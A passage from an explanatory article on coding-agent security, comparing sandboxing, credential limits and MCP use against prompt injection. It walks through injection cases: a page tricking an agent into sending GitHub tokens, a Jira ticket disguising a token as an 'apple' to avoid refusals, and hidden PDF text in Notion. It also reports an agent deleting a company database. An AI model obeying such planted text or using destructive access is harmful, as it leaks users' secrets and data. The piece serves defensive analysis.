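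A programmer can give each coding agent its own cache. But two agents working on the same project still need to share the code, and either could leave instructions there for the other. Green's objection therefore applies more to the growing number of people who run several agents than to someone who runs one on a laptop.

### Credentials matter as much as isolation

A sandbox protects the programmer's own disk, but a company's database is usually on another computer. Even inside the strongest micro-VM, an agent can delete that database if it can connect to it and has credentials that allow deletion. Those credentials were the important issue when the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026.

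Gondolin wouldn't necessarily have helped. If the programmer had allowed requests to the service that manages the database, Gondolin would have added the real credentials to a deletion request, just as it adds the GitHub token. A direct database connection needs an exception to Gondolin's network rules, and its traffic skips the checks on web requests. For these connections, Earendil recommends short-lived credentials with minimal permissions, and preferably a development database.

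CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, illustrates the same distinction with an agent that booked gym sessions. The agent's permissions limited which part of the booking service it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. A sandbox could not provide the rule it needed, restricting it to one customer's reservations.

Companies are giving agents more access. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access was now routine. Failures were becoming less likely, but the damage one could do was growing.

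In September 2025, Willison advised giving agents credentials for test systems where possible, and setting a tight budget on any credential that can spend money. When he wanted Claude Code to investigate slow start-up times at the hosting company Fly.io, he created a separate organisation there with a $5 limit and issued a key that worked only within it. The agent could not use that key to access his other applications or spend more than $5.

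## Prompt injection through web pages, tools and extensions

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but hostile text can still arrive in the material the agent needs. In August 2025, Ronacher called agents "inherently unsafe", noting that they have internet access and that attackers can prompt-inject them. He offered no solution and expected the "tail risks" (rare but severe outcomes) of letting agents run code to remain. He also wrote very little about exfiltration, and did not discuss what an attacker might steal from a programmer or how the data would get out.

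In an October 2025 talk, Willison advised assuming that anyone who can get text into the model's context (the text it works from) fully controls what the agent does next. An agent set up like Ronacher's takes in text from many people.

### How outside text reaches the agent

Web access gives an agent two parts of the lethal trifecta, because the pages it fetches are untrusted content and its requests can carry data out. Willison's talk included a test page that Rehberger wrote to trick OpenHands, another coding agent. The page contained a request for help "debugging" some settings. An agent that complied would search the computer's environment variables for GitHub tokens and send any it found to Rehberger's server as part of a web address.

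A signed-in browser can supply all three parts by itself. The programmer's accounts contain private data, the pages contain other people's text, and the agent can submit a form or send a message. In June 2025 Ronacher's agent controlled such a browser through Playwright, a browser-automation tool. According to Willison, it was the only MCP server Ronacher used. By January 2026 Ronacher had replaced it with a skill that controls the browser through its debugging interface. Changing the tool does not change what the accounts expose.

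A coding agent may use a programmer's browser without being set up to do so. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) described asking Claude Code in June to find the cause of a stray scrollbar. He left the room and returned to see it open a window in his regular Firefox, although he had not told it to use a browser.

GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, can also supply all three. *What is Codemode* (Ronacher, 2026) includes a session from October in which his agent used `gh` to fetch up to 100 open issues, with their descriptions and comments. On a public project, strangers write much of that text. If the programmer has signed in to `gh`, the agent can usually also read private repositories and post in public ones.

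What an MCP server supplies depends on the service behind it. Taylor, in *Building MCP Servers That Actually Work*, cites an attack through GitHub's server that combined untrusted content, private data and outward communication. Other servers supply only one part, and the agent already has the rest. Willison, in *39 posts tagged “model-context-protocol”*, recounts a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs from August 2025:

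1. An attacker emails a company's support address, and the company's software automatically turns the email into a ticket in Jira, a task tracker.
2. A developer asks Cursor to look at the ticket, which it reads through the Jira MCP server.
3. Instructions disguised as an error message tell the agent to find a login token in the repository. They call the token an "apple", because models often refuse plain requests to steal keys.
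4. The agent, at least some of the time, sends the token to the attacker's website and reports that it has fixed a timeout.

Jira supplied only the untrusted content. Cursor replied that it knew of the problem and advised users to install only servers that access trusted content. Willison thought this advice was hard to follow because attackers have so many ways to get text into a model's input. A ticket tracker that accepts nothing from outsiders would also be much less useful.

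Third-party packages are dangerous in two ways. The agent may read their documentation and source code, which are untrusted content. Willison had told Claude Code to look through his project's dependencies for the scrollbar bug, because he knew the model was good at it. A malicious package can also run its own code with access to the user's files and network connection, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade a model of anything. *Dependencies are a Liability* (2026) mentions a number of such attacks in the past few years on Python and npm, the JavaScript package registry. An agent in YOLO mode can install a package without the programmer seeing its name.

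### Ronacher's habits and what they protect

Ronacher uses few MCP servers, lets his agent write its own skills, and prefers generated code to new dependencies. Each of these reduces exposure to outside text or code, but he gives other reasons for these habits, so the security benefits below are inferences.

In July 2025 Ronacher objected that MCP tools are hard to combine, because each result usually has to pass back through the model before the next step. He also said they use too much context, and suggested comparing GitHub's MCP server with `gh` on the same task. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley, whom Willison quoted that August, estimated that GitHub's server added 93 tools and took up 55,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. That was almost a third of the context he thought an agent such as Cursor had available.

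By December Ronacher had stopped using MCP servers. In *Skills vs Dynamic MCP Loadouts*, Ronacher (2025) explained that the server for Sentry, his former employer, used about 8,000 tokens as soon as it loaded. Servers also kept changing their tools. Sentry's had switched its search syntax to ordinary language, and his written advice to the agent was hindering it before he noticed.

That instability is also a security problem. A server's descriptions of its tools go into the model's context, so a server that can change them at any time could add hostile instructions after a programmer has checked the server. A programmer who uses fewer servers has to trust fewer outsiders. But the benefit is modest for Ronacher, because `gh` gives his agent much the same access to GitHub as the server would.

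His rule of not downloading skills probably protects him more. An agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so the writer of a malicious skill does not need to disguise an order as an error message. In January 2026 Ronacher wrote that his skills were "hand-crafted by my clanker [slang for a robot] and not downloaded from anywhere". He had nothing against the alternatives and just found this way "easy and natural".

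A homemade skill can still expose an agent to text written by strangers. Error reports, for example, often include text that visitors typed into a website, and an agent may read the same report through a skill or an MCP server. An agent that has read a malicious web page could also copy the page's instructions into a skill, which would load them again in later sessions. Ronacher called his Sentry skill "probably quite buggy" and left its maintenance to Claude, so he might not notice a malicious instruction in it.

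Ronacher said in June 2025 that he preferred generated code to dependencies, and warned against careless upgrades that break things. In January 2026 he said he also asks his agent to point out new dependencies when it reviews code. This may be the most valuable of the three habits, since a malicious package works even if the model resists every prompt injection. Generated code can have its own security flaws, but an attacker has to find them before exploiting them.

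### Pi adopts MCP

Ronacher's company, Earendil, changed its position on MCP in September 2026, when *You Said No MCP!* (2026) announced that Pi now supported it. *Pi 1.0* (2026) listed the feature in the release of 1 October. The company wrote that MCP had improved and that newer models can load tool descriptions later in a conversation, but it did not give security as a reason for the change. It still considered MCP tools hard to combine and addressed this with codemode, in which the model writes a short JavaScript program that calls several tools and processes their results.

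The JavaScript runs in its own sandbox with no network or file system, but it can call Pi's other tools, including the shell. The sandbox therefore protects less than it seems to, because an attacker whose instructions reach the model can still use anything the shell can access.

Codemode can keep some hostile text away from the agent's main model, though. In Ronacher's GitHub session, a program passed each issue to a separate classifier, which rated the writer's mood and frustration. The main model needed to see only the ratings, so a comment telling it to upload a key would have been unlikely to influence it. Ronacher described codemode as a way to combine tools and save context, not as a defence. He noted that agents often inspect five to ten items first to learn their format, and the protection is lost when they do, because the main model then reads strangers' text.

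He also explained that the program that manages the model, which he calls the harness, is trusted, while shell commands run in an execution environment that may be a sandbox such as Gondolin. Codemode runs on the harness side, outside Gondolin, so Gondolin's network limits presumably do not apply to Codemode's MCP calls. A programmer who restricts the shell to one website could then give data another way out by connecting an MCP server that sends messages.

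### Willison's defence of MCP

In September 2026 Willison responded to an article that said MCP had been a bad idea from the start. He agreed that there is "almost no reason" to use it with a full terminal agent that has unrestricted internet access, since the agent can contact services directly. For anything "less YOLO", he argued, MCP makes it much easier to control which services the agent can reach, sign in without showing the agent the keys, let users connect more services, and log what the agent does.

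Most of this is compatible with Ronacher's practice. Ronacher was describing a programmer's own agent, which has a shell and can already reach almost anything. Willison was defending MCP for people building more limited products, such as an assistant that can read a calendar but has no shell. Willison had stopped using MCP with coding agents by October 2025.

Ronacher and Willison did disagree about those limited products. Ronacher wrote in July 2025 that people should avoid MCP in its then-current form even for tasks outside programming, because generated code combines steps better. His argument is about getting work done and doesn't address Willison's point about keys. An agent that writes its own code to sign in to a service normally has to handle the key, and an attacker can then use hostile text to ask for it. In his December post, Ronacher mentioned authentication only as a practical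 nuisance. Willison has the better argument on security for products without a shell.

MCP does not prevent prompt injection, however. The Jira attack arrived through an MCP server, and the stolen token came from the repository. Limiting an agent to a few services helps only if those services are safe together. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram reported that hidden text in a PDF could make the agent in Notion, a note-taking product, leak a customer list through its web-search tool. Willison has highlighted Tim Kellogg's proposal to label each tool red if it can bring in untrusted instructions and blue if it can do something critical, so that agents can avoid combining them. An unrestricted shell would need both labels, so the scheme suits Willison's limited products much better than Ronacher's setup.

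Programmers who want a shell can get some of the same protection without MCP, from a sandbox such as Gondolin or Willison's.

### How common the attacks are

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that collects two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers first looked for typical phrases, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each passage looked out of place, and people checked the results.

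Many of the real injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions to keep AI tools away. A small number tried to steal data, and several sites carried commands to delete all the files on the reader's computer. Google considered these attempts crude and found few of the more advanced methods that researchers had already published. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the number of pages behind that figure. Its search also missed injections with unfamiliar wording and did not cover most social media.

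In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. At that rate, an agent that opened 50 random pages a day would encounter an injection about every five or six years, which might well target a search engine or a hiring tool. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, so a programmer looking at the same page would not see them.

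Programmers' agents do not read web pages at random, though. An attacker can target them by posting in a popular project's issue tracker, and surveys of web pages provide little evidence of how often that happens.

### How often the attacks succeed

Khodayari and colleagues also ran 5,200 controlled trials on 13 models, giving them web pages in four formats. The models followed the injected instructions in at most 8% of cases, and that figure came from smaller models reading plain text. Formats that preserved the page's structure lowered the rate.

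Trajectory Labs ran the trials closest to Ronacher's use, on Claude Code. With the checks off, 0.09% of attempts against the latest models succeeded. Rehberger succeeded far more often with an attack he built specifically for auto mode, but he made only a few attempts.

Even a success rate of 0.09% can matter over many attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.0009, that is about 9% for 100 attempts and 59% for 1,000. One programmer is unlikely to meet 1,000 hostile texts by chance, but an attacker who places one text in the documentation of a popular package may reach 1,000 agents and have the same 59% chance of succeeding against at least one.

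Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to react similarly each time it reads the same text. Many attacks therefore almost never work, while a few work most of the time. The 0.09% is an average over one set of attacks, and Rehberger's result shows that a new attack's success rate can be far from that average. Ronacher's risk therefore depends less on how many pages his agent reads than on whether someone with a working attack can post it where the agent will read it, such as Pi's public issue tracker.
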